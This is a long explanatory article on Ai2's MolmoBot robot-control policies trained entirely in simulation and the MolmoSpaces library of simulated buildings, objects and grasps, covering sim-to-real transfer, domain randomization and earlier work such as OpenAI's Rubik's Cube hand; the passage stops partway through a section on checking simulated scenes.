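# MolmoBot and MolmoSpaces, Ai2's robot models trained entirely in simulation

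## What Ai2 released and the ideas behind it

On 11 March 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released MolmoBot, a family of open models for controlling robots. Each is a policy, a trained model that turns camera images, joint positions and an instruction into robot movements. Most such policies learn from recordings of real robots at work. MolmoBot's robot recordings all came from a simulator, and Ai2 ran the trained policies on physical robots with no further training. *MolmoB0T* (Deshpande, Guru and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main MolmoBot policy succeeded in 79.2% of attempts at real tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, compared with 39.2% for π0.5-DROID, a policy that the company Physical Intelligence trained on real robot data.

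That result goes against a common view in the field that a policy trained in a simulator needs at least some real data, or some extra training on the task at hand, before it works on a real robot. Ai2's release post, *MolmoBot* (2026), proposed that a policy would also work in the real world if the simulated rooms, objects and camera positions were varied enough. Ranjay Krishna, who directed Ai2's PRIOR research team, called this "the opposite bet" to adding more real data, as quoted in The AI Economy's *Ai2 Rethinks Robotics Training With a Simulation-First Approach to Physical AI* (2026). Ai2 also had a practical motive, since real recordings are expensive and often proprietary, whereas any laboratory with enough computing power can run a simulator.

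Ai2 released the models on 11 March. The paper followed on the preprint server arXiv in mid-March and was last revised on 10 November. On 27 March Ai2 published the training and evaluation code, the 1.7 million simulated recordings (MolmoBot-Data) and the program that generates them (MolmoBot-Engine). Ai2's model card, *MolmoBot-DROID*, lists an Apache 2.0 licence for the tabletop arm's policy, so companies as well as universities may use and modify it.

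Researchers at Ai2, the University of Washington, UCLA, Princeton and the Technical University of Darmstadt wrote *MolmoB0T*. Microsoft Research has also listed the paper on its site since 2 April 2026, probably because some of the researchers changed jobs. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported in March that two of them, Farhadi and Krishna, were expected to join Microsoft while keeping their university posts. News of Farhadi's departure from Ai2 had come on 12 March, one day after the MolmoBot release.

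### MolmoSpaces is not a robot model

MolmoBot is a set of robot models. MolmoSpaces is a library of simulated buildings, objects and ways of gripping them, together with a benchmark for testing policies, and it cannot control a robot. Ai2 launched MolmoSpaces on 11 February with *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026), the same day that Kim, Pumacay and colleagues submitted the accompanying paper, *MolmoSpaces* (2026). Some press coverage blurred the difference between the two releases. The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* called them "two new open-source systems", although MolmoSpaces was no longer new in March.

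The mix-up may come from the March announcement on Ai2's news page, which introduced "MolmoBot and MolmoSpaces" together. MolmoBot-Engine places a simulated robot in a MolmoSpaces room, has it carry out a task and records the result. The MolmoBot policies learn from those recordings.

### From an instruction to a movement

One test task in a real kitchen had the instruction "put the banana in the brown bowl", and there was also a black bowl on the table. The robot was a single arm with a gripper and a camera on its wrist. A second camera stood nearby with a view of the table.

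The policy receives an image from each camera, the current angles of the arm's joints and the sentence. The main version of MolmoBot also receives one frame from a moment earlier. The policy then predicts the next 16 actions, each consisting of a target angle for every joint and a command for the gripper. The arm's own controller drives the motors towards these targets, so the policy doesn't need to calculate electric currents or motor forces.

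An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions predicted at once. The arm carries out only the first eight of the 16 actions, at 15 per second, which takes a little over half a second. Then the policy takes in fresh images and predicts another 16. Predicting in chunks makes movement smoother than deciding each action separately, and discarding the second half of each chunk lets the policy correct itself if the banana has rolled. Deshpande and colleagues allowed 900 actions per attempt, which is about a minute, or about 112 rounds of this loop. The policy reaches, grips, lifts and lets go by repeating the same prediction process, without having to write out a plan with separate steps for the banana and the bowl.

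The team ran six attempts per policy with this instruction. The banana lay between the bowls in three of them and closer to the wrong bowl in the other three. MolmoBot succeeded in all six, and π0.5-DROID in five. Six attempts are too few to show which policy is better, and the two may well be equally good with bananas in this kitchen. The large difference in the overall result came from other objects and other rooms.

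A policy usually learns to predict useful joint angles through behaviour cloning, which trains it to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded example of a robot doing a task: the images, the joint positions and the action at every moment. During training, the policy receives the images and joint positions from one moment of a recording and predicts the actions that come next. The training program compares the prediction with the recorded actions and adjusts the policy's parameters to shrink the difference, repeating this many millions of times. The policy learns only what the demonstrator did in similar situations, and receives no reward for getting the banana into the bowl.

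Behaviour cloning therefore has a known weakness. A small error moves the arm to a position slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where the next prediction is a little worse, and errors can build up until the gripper misses the object. The remedy is demonstrations that cover many situations, including recoveries from mistakes. A person or an automated system has to produce these demonstrations.

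The demonstrator is usually a person. In teleoperation, someone steers the robot remotely, for instance with a hand-held controller, while a computer records the demonstration. To show the scale of such efforts, Ai2 cites the public dataset DROID, which holds 76,000 teleoperated demonstrations, about 350 hours, from 13 institutions. It also cites Google's robot model RT-1, for which gathering 130,000 demonstrations took 17 months. Physical Intelligence's models, including π0.5, also learn from teleoperation. MolmoBot's demonstrations came from a program instead. The program can read the exact position of every object in a simulator, so it can compute a path to the banana without having to find it in an image.

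A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a model already trained on images and text. That earlier training connects the word "banana" with what a banana looks like, so robot demonstrations don't have to teach this, though they still have to teach the policy how to move. π0.5 and the main MolmoBot policy are both VLAs. The MolmoBot policy is built on Molmo2, Ai2's open model for images, video and text.

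### The two robots

The arm in the kitchen was a Franka FR3, a fixed arm with seven joints. Ai2 used it in the DROID setup, with the gripper and cameras that the DROID project chose for its data collection. Several institutions have the same equipment, so policies from different developers can run on the same hardware. Deshpande and colleagues did this at two institutions, on three physical robots.

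The second robot, the RB-Y1 from Rainbow Robotics, has two arms on a wheeled base. It is much harder to control, with 23 independent movements in all. Each arm has seven joints, the torso has six, and the base can drive in any direction and turn. Its three cameras sit on the head and the two wrists. Ai2 used the RB-Y1 to pick up and put down objects in a room and to operate articulated objects, which have hinged or sliding parts, such as doors and drawers. The base matters when the robot pulls a door open, because it has to roll back at the right speed while its hand follows the handle's arc.

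Ai2 trained separate MolmoBot policies for the FR3 and the RB-Y1. Policies for the FR3 output the joint angles that the arm should reach, whereas those for the RB-Y1 output changes from the current angles, along with a small shift or turn of the base. Deshpande and colleagues had established policies to compare with on the FR3 but no suitable ones on the RB-Y1, so the RB-Y1 success rates are hard to compare with those in other work.

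### What a simulator computes

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how bodies move under forces. At any instant it stores the positions $q$ and velocities $v$ of all joints and loose objects. To find out what happens next, it solves an equation for the accelerations $a$. In MuJoCo, the physics engine behind MolmoBot's data, the equation has this form:

$$M(q)\,a + c(q,v) = \tau + J^{\top} f$$

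$M$ describes the masses and how they are distributed, $c$ covers gravity and the effects of rotation, and $\tau$ represents the motor forces. In the last term, the matrix $J^{\top}$ converts the contact forces $f$, including friction, into forces on the joints and objects. The simulator uses the accelerations to move everything forward in time, typically by a few thousandths of a second, and then solves the equation again. A separate program, the renderer, draws what each simulated camera would record.

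Contact is the difficult part to simulate. When the gripper closes on the banana, $f$ has to keep the fingers from passing through the peel and produce enough friction to carry the fruit's weight. Ai2's earlier simulators avoided the problem with what Ai2 calls "magic grasps", which counted an object as held once it came inside a sphere around the gripper. This was good enough for research on navigating a house, but it is useless for learning how to hold something, because a policy could miss the banana by a few centimetres and still succeed.

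Even with proper contact forces, cloth and other objects that change shape are much harder to simulate than a rigid mug or a hinged door, and MolmoBot-Engine leaves them out.

### The gap between simulator and reality

Even a careful simulation only approximates the real world. The sim-to-real gap is the set of differences in appearance and physics between a simulator and the real world that make policies fail on real robots. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) attributes this gap to the simplifications every simulation relies on. An earlier survey, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2020), describes mismatches in both sensing (what reaches the robot's sensors) and actuation (what its motors do).

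The gap between simulation and reality is partly visual. A rendered banana may be too evenly yellow, with shadows too sharp and none of the grain or blur of a real camera image. A policy trained only on such bananas may fail to recognise a brown-spotted one under a kitchen lamp. The physical part of the gap appears on contact. A real banana gives slightly under the gripper, its weight and the friction of its peel differ from the simulated values, and a real arm follows commands with some delay. Any of these differences can make the robot drop the banana with a grasp that worked in the simulator. Behaviour cloning adds to the problem, because the demonstrations may not have covered what to do after a drop.

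One way to narrow the gap is to make the simulator more accurate. Another is to mix real demonstrations into the training data. MolmoBot relies mainly on domain randomization, which means varying lighting, textures, cameras and physics during training so that the real world looks like one more variation. In symbols, let $\xi$ stand for all the settings of a simulated scene, and let $L(\theta,\xi)$ be the error of a policy with parameters $\theta$ on demonstrations from that scene. Training then looks for the parameters with the lowest average error over settings drawn at random from a range $p$:

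$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[L(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

The hope is that the real kitchen lies within the range covered by $p$, or close enough to it, so no single $\xi$ has to match it. That range must be wide enough to include real scenes, but not so wide that the policy uses its capacity on scenes no robot will meet. Ai2 made it wide. For example, Deshpande and colleagues placed the second camera at random anywhere in a full circle around the workspace, at varying heights and distances, so a policy could not rely on memorising where the gripper usually appears in the image. They did not try to make the training images photorealistic.

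### What "zero-shot" excludes

Zero-shot transfer here means running a simulation-trained policy on a real robot with no real robot data and no further training. MolmoBot therefore used no teleoperated demonstrations at any stage and had no practice runs in the test rooms. The policy first handled real objects, such as a banana, during the test.

"Zero-shot" can mean two things in this comparison. π0.5-DROID also had no extra training in the test rooms, so it was zero-shot in that sense too. Unlike MolmoBot, however, it had learned from real demonstrations on the same kind of arm in other places.

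Some real-world data did go into MolmoBot, although The AI Economy described robots working "without requiring any real-world data". Molmo2 had learned from real images before its robot training started. The physical behaviour of the simulated FR3 in MolmoSpaces is also based partly on measurements. Ai2 recorded a real arm pushing and picking up cubes of known weight, then adjusted the simulated arm until it behaved similarly, a procedure called system identification. The simulated cameras imitate particular commercial models. None of this gave the policy a real demonstration to copy, so the claim of zero-shot transfer holds in the sense that roboticists use the term. Repeating the method with a different arm would still require an afternoon or more of laboratory measurements on that arm, or trust in the manufacturer's figures.

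Deshpande and colleagues expect that a robot in regular use may still need real data from the place where it works, including recordings of its own failures and of people stepping in to correct it.

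## Training robots in simulation before 2026

Deshpande and colleagues set out to refute doubts about using simulation for manipulation, which means moving objects with a gripper or a hand. There were good reasons for these doubts. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) pointed out that physics simulators leave out play in a robot's gears, wear, and the slight bending of parts that ought to be rigid. They also described system identification as slow and error-prone. Ai2 itself acknowledged that the most capable manipulation systems of 2025 had learned from large amounts of real data.

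Yet networks trained in simulators had been guiding real robots for almost a decade by then. How strong the doubt seems depends on which robot one considers and how much help it had from outside the simulator.

### Random colours instead of realistic images

Tobin's team, at OpenAI and UC Berkeley, trained a neural network to find an object on a table from a single webcam image. The training images came from MuJoCo, the physics engine that Ai2 later used, and were not designed to look realistic. For each image, the program randomly chose the lighting, object positions, camera angle and surface patterns, which were flat colours, gradients or checkerboards. It also added up to ten distracting objects to the table. Because colours changed at random between images, the network could recognise its target only by shape and size.

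The team then took 480 photographs of eight kinds of real geometric block. The network's estimates of the blocks' positions were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, but were still accurate enough to be useful. Using two of the most reliable detectors, a real robot picked the right block out of clutter in 38 of 40 trials. With another detector, it picked up a can of Spam from among other groceries in nine of ten trials.

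To find out which kinds of variety mattered, the team removed them one at a time. Errors on real images rose markedly when the training scenes used fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving out the distracting objects raised the average error in cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. With enough simulated images, training the network on real photographs first made little difference, though the team had expected it to be necessary. This was early support for training entirely in simulation, as Ai2 did nine years later.

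The task was very narrow, though. The network only estimated where the object was. Ordinary motion-planning software then moved the arm and carried out a grasp prescribed by the team, so nothing learned in simulation had to handle contact. The team trained a separate detector for each object and kept the simulated table at a fixed height. They also randomized the camera's position only within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box around the real camera's approximate position, a far smaller range than MolmoBot's.

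### One hand and one cube

The difficulty in OpenAI's next well-known project was controlling the contact between a robot hand and a Rubik's Cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a five-fingered hand to turn the cube's faces without dropping it. An existing program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to carry out the turns. The policy learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It earned 5 points for each completed turn and smaller amounts for getting closer to the goal, and it lost 20 points for a drop. The hand practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, all in simulation.

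This time the team randomized physics as well as appearance, including friction, gravity, the cube's size and mass, and delays in the motors. Choosing ranges that were neither too narrow nor too wide was a problem in itself. Engineers had previously set them by hand, going back and forth between simulator and robot. Akkaya and colleagues automated this. Let $\lambda_i$ be one setting of the simulator, such as the friction of the fingertips. The program draws it with equal probability from anywhere between a lower and an upper limit:

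$$\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^L,\ \phi_i^H)$$

For the control policy, both limits of each setting start at the same calibrated value, so there is no randomness at first. From time to time, the program fixes one setting at one of its limits and tests the policy there. If the average result is good enough, the program moves that limit outwards by a small step, and if the result is poor, it moves the limit back in. The range therefore widens only as fast as the policy learns to handle it. By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s², and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

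The benefit of the wider ranges is clearest in a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a plain block to up to 50 orientations in a row. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but 2.7 on the real hand. The best policy trained with automatic ranges, which also trained for much longer, did only slightly better in simulation, averaging 46.7, but averaged 32.0 on the real hand. The network that estimated the cube's position from camera images also depended heavily on randomization. Without it, the network's orientation error was 4 degrees in simulated images and 129 degrees in real ones, compared with 6.5 and 7.8 degrees with randomization.

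On the cube itself, the best policy got at least halfway through a standard scrambling sequence in six of ten trials and completed it in two. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the system had to estimate this from cameras alone, the hand got halfway in two trials and finished in none. After two weeks of training, neither the policy with hand-picked ranges nor one with automatic ranges ever got halfway, although the automatic one averaged 3.8 successful moves and the hand-picked one 1.8. The famous result therefore took months of computing as well as automatic ranges.

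OpenAI's team also recorded how the real hand's joints moved and adjusted the simulated hand to match. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually build and calibrate a simulator that is close to the real set-up before they randomize around it. Success could depend closely on that set-up. An earlier OpenAI policy had averaged 18.8 turns of the block, but it averaged 4.0 when the team ran it again after modifying the hardware. In its announcement, OpenAI called friction and elasticity "incredibly difficult to measure and model" for objects as complex as these.

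By 2019, OpenAI had shown that a policy trained entirely in simulation could do delicate manipulation on a real robot, so skills that depend on contact can transfer from a simulator. But it had shown this for only one hand, in one purpose-built cage, with one kind of object. A household robot has to work in unmeasured rooms and pick up objects that nobody has modelled.

### Ai2's simulated houses

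Ai2 started with simulated rooms. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) presented 120 kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, which artists had built by hand from reference photographs. A simulated agent, in effect an upright capsule 1.8 m tall, followed commands such as "move ahead" and "pick up object". The agent had no fingers to control, and a single command picked up an object if it was close, visible and unobstructed. Policies that learned to navigate in these rooms also worked on real robots after some fine-tuning.

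A policy can more or less memorise 120 rooms, so *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program that generates houses. It starts from a specification such as one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room, draws an outer wall and divides the space into rooms. Then it adds doors and lights, furnishes the rooms from a library of 1,633 objects, and picks colours and materials. The program generated 10,000 houses in an hour on one workstation. Results improved as the team trained on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 houses, though all the tests were in simulators.

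Work on simulation-trained robots extended to real buildings with SPOC, a policy for a wheeled robot with an arm. Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) generated about 200,000 simulated houses and had a program demonstrate tasks in them, such as finding a mug. The program had access to the floor plan and the location of every object, so it took the shortest path to the mug. SPOC learned by behaviour cloning to take the same steps from camera images alone.

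Shortest-path demonstrations contain no searching because they are made with the target's location already known. A robot in an unfamiliar house has to search, so there was good reason to expect that imitating these demonstrations would fail. In earlier work by other researchers, policies that imitated shortest paths found their target in 4.4% of attempts, compared with about 35% for policies that imitated people. Ehsani and colleagues suspected that training in too few houses was part of the problem. They trained two policies on 100,000 demonstrations each, and the one with demonstrations from 100 houses succeeded in 43.5% of attempts, compared with 57.0% for the one with 10,000 houses. SPOC also looked into rooms and turned back when the target wasn't there, which no demonstration had shown.

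In real buildings, without further training, SPOC found the requested object in 50.0% of attempts, close to its 55.0% in simulation. Most failures came from not recognising the object. A version that used a separate object detector to mark the target reached 83.3%, nearly matching the 85.0% it had reached in simulation with perfect detection.

In the pick-up task, the version with the detector brought its gripper to within 6 cm of the target in 86.7% of attempts, but the robot ended up holding the object in only 46.7%. SPOC had not learned to grasp, because its simulator used a "magic grasp" that worked from up to 6 cm away. On the real robot, a separate grasping routine took over at that distance, and most of the failures came after it did.

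### Why gripping is harder to simulate than driving

A robot driving through a house should touch only the floor, so its simulator can model movement very crudely as long as it renders plausible views and tracks where the walls and furniture are. SPOC, for example, drove in steps of 20 cm. Most navigation errors are small and can be undone. If a real wheel slips and the robot moves only 18 cm, the next camera image is slightly different and the policy continues from there.

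Gripping depends on forces that no camera image shows directly. Suppose two fingers press on a cup from opposite sides, each with force $N$. If $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between finger and cup, $m$ the cup's mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, the fingers can hold the cup only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

A cup of 300 g weighs about 3 newtons. If each finger presses with 5 newtons, the friction coefficient $\mu$ has to be at least about 0.3. A simulator that assumes 0.4 will record a successful lift, but a real, wet cup with a coefficient of 0.2 will slide out of the same grip. The formula also leaves out the twisting that starts when the fingers close far from the cup's centre of mass. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because a tipped cup needs a different grasp from the one that failed.

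Small details of shape can matter as much as friction. Akkaya and colleagues built their simulated Rubik's Cube from 26 separate pieces, which jammed when their edges were perfectly sharp. Bevelling the edges by 1.4 mm let the faces turn well enough.

Some kinds of gripping are much less sensitive than others to errors in simulated friction. A firm two-finger gripper can hold a rigid mug by squeezing harder than necessary, even if the friction value is well off, but turning a cube inside a hand leaves little room for error. Picking up and placing rigid objects, the task on which MolmoBot later beat π0.5-DROID, is near the easy end of this range. It still requires much better simulated physics than SPOC's navigation did, and Ai2 built MolmoSpaces to try to provide it.

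### What real demonstrations cost

Training on real robots avoids these problems because the friction is real, but collecting the data takes a lot of human time. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *RT-1*, used 13 robots and collected only about 20 demonstrations a day from each. The resulting policy followed more than 700 instructions that it had trained on, with a success rate of 97%, but it had learned almost everything in a few kitchens. The team did its large-scale data collection in a training area modelled on two real office kitchens, then tested the policy in those two kitchens as well.

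In *DROID* (2024), Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues set out to fix this lack of variety. They counted the different workspaces in each large dataset. Moving the robot to another corner of a kitchen counted as a new workspace, but rearranging the objects did not. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) is the largest of the three collections below because it pools existing datasets, including RT-1's, from 22 types of robot.

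| Collection | Demonstrations | Workspaces | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 130,000 | 2 | 13 robots, 17 months |
| Open X-Embodiment | 1.4 million | 311 | pooled from existing datasets |
| DROID | 76,000 | 564 | 18 robots, 50 people, 12 months |

For each DROID session, someone wheeled a desk with a robot arm on it to a new place. The collector set up the cameras, calibrated them with a checkerboard, entered the possible tasks into a laptop, and then steered the arm with the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset. After about 20 minutes of recording, the collector moved on. The dataset's 350 hours average seven per collector over a year-long project. The collectors surely had other work, but much of the effort probably went into tasks other than recording. The total excludes about 16,000 failed attempts.

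DROID's variety improved the policies trained with it. In tests on six tasks in four locations, they did 20% better on average than the best earlier methods using existing datasets.

Physical Intelligence went further in the same direction. *π0* (2024) describes a VLA trained on recordings from many types of robot. *π0.5* (2025) added web data and training in breaking jobs into smaller steps. The resulting policy cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never encountered, in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. No policy trained purely in simulation had done anything comparable, which was probably the sceptics' best argument.

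According to Deshpande and colleagues, π0-DROID and π0.5-DROID were each trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world recordings, then fine-tuned on DROID. Recording 10,000 hours would take one person five years at 2,000 working hours a year, even if the robot were never idle, and the experience of collecting DROID suggests that it often is. Cheaper methods exist, such as hand-held grippers that people can use without a robot, but each extra hour of data still takes an extra hour of somebody's time, whereas a simulator can produce more data with more computers.

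### The nearest predecessors

Many groups had already mixed simulated demonstrations into their training data. NVIDIA's GR00T project, for example, uses simulation to multiply human demonstrations, with real robot recordings at the top of what the company calls a data pyramid. During 2025, several other projects relied much more heavily on simulation. The descriptions of them below come mostly from Ai2, which had an interest in making its own work look different.

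GraspVLA, which Deng, Yan and colleagues published in May 2025, came closest to MolmoBot. Before any fine-tuning, its robot training used only synthetic grasping data, which its developers call "billion-scale" in the paper's title. Ai2 objects in its release post that GraspVLA used a single stationary robot and a camera in a fixed position, and that the developers released neither the data nor the program that generated it. The fixed camera is the more serious limitation because users have to copy the original set-up. Deshpande and colleagues add that the policy was limited to one basic skill.

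They say the same of ArticuBot (2025), which learned in large-scale simulation to operate articulated objects such as cabinets. In December 2025, Xue, He and colleagues published a door-opening policy for a humanoid robot, also trained in simulation, that turned camera images directly into movements. Deshpande and colleagues cite this policy as an example of simulated data used for a narrow purpose. In all three projects, robots learned their movements from simulated data, so it was not new in March 2026 for a real robot to grasp something or open a door using movements learned in simulation.

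InternVLA-M1 (October 2025), a VLA, and InternData-A1 (November 2025), a synthetic dataset for training VLAs, both aimed at general-purpose policies. According to Deshpande and colleagues, both still needed extra training for each task. Ai2's post says InternVLA transferred to real robots only after fine-tuning on a digital twin, a simulation that closely matched the real test set-up. This step could have been done without real robot recordings, but it required knowing the test room in advance and rebuilding it in software, so the result was not zero-shot in the sense that Ai2 claims for MolmoBot.

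Most of MolmoBot's techniques had been used before. Randomizing textures and camera positions goes back at least to Tobin's team, and randomized physics was in use before the Rubik's Cube project. ProcTHOR had shown how to generate thousands of houses, and SPOC had shown that a policy can learn from a program with complete information about the scene. Ai2 adapted SPOC's design for the smallest MolmoBot policy.

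Earlier simulation-only policies had been specialists, and nobody had shown one beating a strong generalist trained on real data at the generalist's own kind of task. Without any extra training, a single MolmoBot policy followed written instructions for several kinds of pick-and-place task, with unfamiliar objects and no fixed camera position, and it did better than a policy trained on thousands of hours of real recordings. Unlike GraspVLA's developers, Ai2 also released both its data and the program that generated it.

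Ai2's post slightly overstates the training when it says that MolmoBot trained on "contact-rich tasks", since the paper lists contact-rich manipulation among the unsolved problems. For tasks like turning a Rubik's Cube in one hand, the best evidence that training in simulation can be enough was still OpenAI's work from 2019, in which the robot completed the full sequence in two of ten trials.

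## MolmoSpaces, the simulated buildings and objects (February 2026)

Ai2 already had thousands of simulated houses from its research on navigation, but robots in them couldn't hold objects by friction. For MolmoSpaces, Kim and colleagues rebuilt these houses for physics engines that calculate contact forces. They gave the objects masses, collision shapes and, where needed, working joints. They also added more than 100,000 new scenes, about 129,000 downloaded objects and 42 million ways of gripping objects. They used language models for much of the labelling because inspecting that many objects by hand would have been impractical.

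### Five sets of scenes

| Set | Scenes | How Ai2 made it | Objects per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen replica | 1 | by hand, from a real kitchen at Ai2 | 8 |
| Hand-made rooms | 120 | by hand, for AI2-THOR | about 30 |
| ProcTHOR houses | 12,000 | with a rule-based program | about 72 |
| ProcTHOR houses with downloaded objects | 110,000 | with the same kind of program | about 105 |
| Language-model scenes | 110,000 | with a language model and a placement program | about 150 |

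The two largest sets hold about 95% of the scenes. The paper also gives lower averages for them, 60 and 97 objects per scene, without explaining the difference. Ai2's online documentation page *Assets and resource manager* lists 120,000 ProcTHOR houses instead of 12,000. This is probably a typo, because the total of 232,000 scenes only adds up with 12,000.

The older sets contain only homes, so the team added other kinds of building by extending Holodeck, an earlier Ai2 program that furnishes rooms from a written description. A language model chooses the furniture and generates rules for arranging the pieces relative to each other and the room, such as placing a bookcase against a wall. A search program then looks for positions that satisfy as many of these rules as possible.

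Kim and colleagues compiled 101 types of building and 546 types of room for Holodeck to furnish. Each scene description names a type of building and one to ten rooms. Homes make up 19.1% of the resulting scenes, while clinics, schools and offices account for about 13% each. The rest include museums, shops, gyms and bakeries.

In 90% of cases, the description also includes a person whose taste the rooms should reflect. The team took these people from a public collection of one-line character sketches, using a language model to pick 52,000 whose interests would show in a room. A "waiting room" might become the favourite waiting room of someone who collects vintage vinyl records, and the language model chooses different furniture and decoration as a result.

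Holodeck's original instructions favoured placing furniture along the walls, which suits a living room but not a classroom, so the team added an option to arrange it in a grid. The program tries different numbers of rows and columns, keeps the arrangement that best fits the room, and can shift the desks slightly so that they don't line up perfectly. It also favours layouts that leave a clear path between doors. This helps a robot on wheels, but may have made some cupboards hard to open.

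### From a downloaded model to a usable object

About 1,600 of the objects come from AI2-THOR, and Ai2 designed them for simulated homes. The other 129,000 come from Objaverse, a public collection of 3D models from the internet. People who make such models usually care about the models' appearance, so a downloaded mug may have no stated weight or reliable size. The file may also include a piece of the table under the mug.

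The team began with 625,000 3D models from Objaverse. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o pictures of each object from several angles and had it estimate the object's size, mass and which way up it belongs. GPT-4o also judged whether a person could pick the object up and whether other things could be placed on or in it. Some of these labels were malformed or unreliable, so the team then gave GPT-4.1 pictures of each model from four sides. GPT-4.1 counted the objects in the file, looked for missing or extra parts, and rated the surface texture from 0 to 9.

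A series of filters then removed most of the models. To stay in, a file had to contain a single object, have a texture rating of at least 4 and take up less than 1.5 MB when compressed. It also had to look similar in different rendering programs. One filter dealt with implausible sizes. Let $s$ be a model's estimated size, and let $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ be the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of $\log s$. The model passes if

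$$Q_1 - k\,(Q_3-Q_1)\ \le\ \log s\ \le\ Q_3 + k\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

The constant $k$ is usually 1.5, and a smaller value makes the filter stricter. Because of the logarithm, a model half the typical size and one twice the typical size count as equally far off.

About one model in five remained. The team set aside 10% of these for validation and another 10% for testing, so that researchers can test a policy on objects it wasn't trained on. The program also needed placement rules for objects in the ProcTHOR houses, so the team matched each kind of object to the most similar AI2-THOR category and reused that category's rules. Removing weapons and anything without a good match left 92,500 objects for these houses.

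According to Kim and colleagues, toys and games make up 16.1% of the 129,000 Objaverse models, and weapons and armour make up 7.4%. Kitchenware, tableware and kitchen utensils together make up only 2.7%, which is still about 3,500 models. The total of 130,000 objects therefore overstates the variety that matters to a kitchen robot.

**Mass.** A simulator can calculate an object's mass from its volume and density. The team compared the simulated masses with a language model's estimates and adjusted the density where they disagreed. Most of the masses are therefore informed guesses, and a simulated kettle may well be somewhat too light or too heavy. A firm two-finger grip can tolerate moderate errors.

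**Collision shapes.** The detailed surface that a camera sees is too complicated for fast contact calculations, so each object also has a simpler, invisible collision shape. Convex shapes, which have no dents or hollows, are the easiest to handle. But a single convex shape around a mug would seal its opening, so a program called CoACD divides the surface into several convex pieces that leave the hollow open.

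The team used these pieces for most objects that a robot might pick up. They mainly used basic shapes, such as boxes, for tables and dressers because contact between two complicated shapes can make objects jitter. Very small or thin items also got basic shapes. People drew these by hand for all the AI2-THOR objects.

A downloaded 3D model of a fridge is normally just a surface, with no information about how the door opens. The team added joints to 22 categories of AI2-THOR object, including doors, fridges and dressers, and recorded each joint's axis, position and range, and whether it turns or slides. They then opened and closed the objects with a remote-controlled simulated FR3 arm, adjusting the joints and the density of the moving parts until the objects behaved plausibly. The resistance of a simulated fridge door therefore depends on the team's judgement, although the simulated arm had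 been matched to measurements of a real one. There is also far less variety among the doors and drawers than among the loose objects.

### 42 million grasps

A grasp in MolmoSpaces is a position and orientation of the gripper relative to an object. Kim and colleagues computed grasps for 48,111 objects, using a model of the two-fingered gripper from the DROID setup.

The program first samples pairs of points where the two fingers could press against each other. Call the points $p_1$ and $p_2$. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the directions pointing straight out of the surface at these points, and $d$ the direction from $p_1$ to $p_2$. In the standard definition, the points are antipodal, or opposed, if

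$$\angle(d,\,-n_1) \le \arctan\mu \quad\text{and}\quad \angle(d,\,n_2) \le \arctan\mu$$

where $\mu$ is again the coefficient of friction. Each finger then pushes directly enough into the surface that it doesn't slide along it. If $\mu$ is 0.4, the push may be up to about 22 degrees away from straight in. Opposite sides of a box meet this condition, but two neighbouring sides don't. On articulated objects, the program samples only the parts meant for holding, such as handles, and rejects any grasp in which the gripper would hit the rest of the object.

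The program groups candidate grasps by position and orientation and tests them evenly across the groups, keeping up to 1,000 successful grasps per object. The aim is to avoid saving hundreds of grasps on a mug that are all small variations of one grip on the rim. An earlier version kept the first 1,000 that passed.

To test a grasp on a rigid object, the program closes the gripper on the object, then shakes and twists the gripper. If the object slips, the program discards the grasp. For an articulated object, the gripper has to move the joint through at least 70% of its range in both directions without losing its hold.

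These tests use a single object in empty space. When the team tried the grasps on objects standing in rooms, many failed because the gripper hit the table or the object slid out as it rose. The team changed the selection to favour contact near the middle of the finger pads, which holds more securely. For pens, forks and credit cards, the selection favours contact close to the fingertips instead, because a thick finger can't get far enough under something that lies flat.

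The test in the room starts with the gripper 4 cm back from the object. The program checks for collisions there, along the approach and at the grasp, then has the gripper close and lift the object or open the joint. Some failures remained after the changes: long objects rotated in the grip, shelves and fridges left too little room for lifting, and some articulated objects rose off their surface instead of opening, as a laptop might.

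The gripper in these tests floats with no arm attached, so a grasp can pass even if a real FR3 could not reach it from where it stands. The published success rates come only from a random sample of the hand-made rooms and the ProcTHOR houses with downloaded objects, and don't measure how well the grasps work in the language-model scenes.

MolmoSpaces has grasps for more objects than any other collection in Ai2's comparison, but it doesn't have the most grasps. GraspGen, a 2025 dataset that the pipeline partly builds on, has 53.1 million grasps for 8,515 objects. A policy that has to handle unfamiliar objects probably benefits more from grasps on more objects than from more grasps on the same ones.

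### Checking the scenes

A room can behave badly in simulation even if each object in it is well made. For example, if a vase starts out overlapping a shelf, the physics engine may push the two apart and send the vase flying. Kim and colleagues therefore simulated each scene for about 20 seconds, saved the positions where everything settled, and ran four tests.

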